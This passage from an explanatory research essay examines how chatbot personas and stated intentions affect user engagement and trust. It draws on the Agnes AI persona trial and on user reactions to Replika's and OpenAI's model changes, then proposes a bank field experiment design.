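The most useful recent test examined personas but not stated intentions. In December 2025, Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform, randomly assigned 9,586 new users a chatbot with either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Both versions used the same model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* that users with the warm persona exchanged 24% more messages with the chatbot, came back more often and had it create 12% more files, such as images and reports.

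The persona raised the number of sessions by 8%, but this figure includes everyone's first session, which users began before they had seen the persona. By a rough calculation from the published averages, return visits rose from about 0.65 to 0.79 per user, or about 20%. The persona raised the number of sessions by only 3% in the first six days, but by 25% and 30% in the next two six-day periods. Counting first sessions may explain part of this trend. If most of them fell in the first period, they would have hidden much of the early effect on return visits.

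The persona's effect on the total time people spent in sessions faded from about 9% in the first six days to 3% in the last six, much as the gap in engagingness shrank in the British trial. Yet users with the warm persona still came back more often. Perhaps people can find a warm chatbot less engaging over time and still return to it. An important difference between the studies is that the British researchers asked participants to come back every weekday, whereas Agnes users who disliked their persona could leave.

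The warm persona's effect also depended on why people used the chatbot. In the first session, it had no detectable effect on people who came with a task (44% of those whose purpose was clear). It increased conversation among people who came to socialise or to learn something. An experiment that asks everyone to discuss their feelings could therefore overstate the effect on users of a product that most people open for other reasons.

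Li and colleagues measured use, not trust. A persona designed to be engaging may also prompt more replies by, for example, asking questions, which users can answer without believing anything the chatbot says. The files don't show that users got what they wanted, either.

Paid samples also contain few of the most attached users, so their averages are poor evidence of how those users would respond. A third of the participants in the British trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from online fan communities, who reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member.

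Disclosures and personas affect real users as well as laboratory participants. The effects could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory, depending on the product and who uses it.

### When a company changes a familiar persona

Companies sometimes run something like the opposite of a priming experiment, by taking away a persona that users already know.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but did not rise around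 the same date in 2022 or after a different Replika update, so seasonal trends or routine complaints about updates can't explain the increase. In March the company let existing users restore their old companions.

The researchers attribute the distress to *identity discontinuity*, the feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual. This explanation fits many of the reactions, but the update also removed a feature people had paid for, and the posts alone don't show how much of the distress was grief for a companion and how much was anger about a subscription. People who were content had less reason to post. No one asked a representative group of users how much they trusted Replika before and after the update.

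Users reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and announced a further withdrawal in early 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some posts did both, and about two-thirds did neither. Many objected to losing the choice of model, and one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

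*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted some 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% dealt mainly with experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Changing a chatbot's persona can therefore also affect trust in its provider, which experiments on fictional products can't detect.

It is also unclear what users had lost. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, rejects that explanation in its title. Users may have noticed differences in style that the assessment missed, or mistaken an unfamiliar manner for a lack of care. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in ability and safety behaviour, not only in tone.

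*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared the two episodes and found more sadness and stronger expressions of loss after the Replika update. But the two products also attract different people.

These cases are good evidence that a persona can matter to some users long after the first session, enough that they protest or ask for refunds. They don't show how common such users are or how the persona alone affected trust, because each company changed several things at once for everybody. If a company introduced such a change to a randomly chosen half of its users first, it could measure the change's effect by comparing the two halves.

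### A field experiment on the whole inference

A bank with a savings chatbot could test all five assumptions together. It would give all customers the same chatbot and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would read a true statement of intent, such as "We built this assistant to help you choose an account. It recommends only our own accounts, and we profit when you open one." Another would read a neutral description of the same length, and the third would read nothing. Within the first two groups, half the customers would see the text once and half at every login.

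Savings accounts would suit a trial of a chatbot in use because independent researchers can work out which account pays a customer the most. They could then record how often customers follow the chatbot's good and bad recommendations. In a large trial, the chatbot's ordinary mistakes would produce enough bad recommendations, so nobody would need to tell it to mislead people.

| Assumption | Comparison that would test it |
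|---|---|
| Users notice and believe the statement | Memory and belief a day later, with the group that read nothing as a check on false memories |
| It counts beside brand and past use | Its effect on new customers and on people who have used the chatbot for six months |
| It lasts | Its effect in the first session and after four weeks, for customers who saw it once or at every login |
| Ratings match behaviour | Its effect on trust ratings and on the recommendations customers follow |
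| Paid participants resemble customers | Its effect on customers and on paid participants who use the same chatbot with imaginary savings |

Only a random sample of customers should answer the trust questions, because asking people about a chatbot's intentions may make them think about intentions. Researchers should compare everyone in each assigned group, including people who missed the statement. They should count how many customers stop using the chatbot, because if a statement drives away sceptics, the remaining customers will look more trusting even though nobody's trust has risen.

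The same design could test the effect of a stated motive, but telling customers that a chatbot cares about them would raise a problem of honesty. A company that already makes this claim could instead remove it from the sign-up page and app for a random half of new users.

The trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect an effect on reliance of *d* = 0.12, the figure from the earlier rough calculation. If only half the customers notice the statement, the average effect falls to 0.06 and each group needs about 4,400 people. Agnes AI had slightly more than that in each of its two groups, so a company could run a trial of this size, though comparing new with long-standing customers would take several times as many people.
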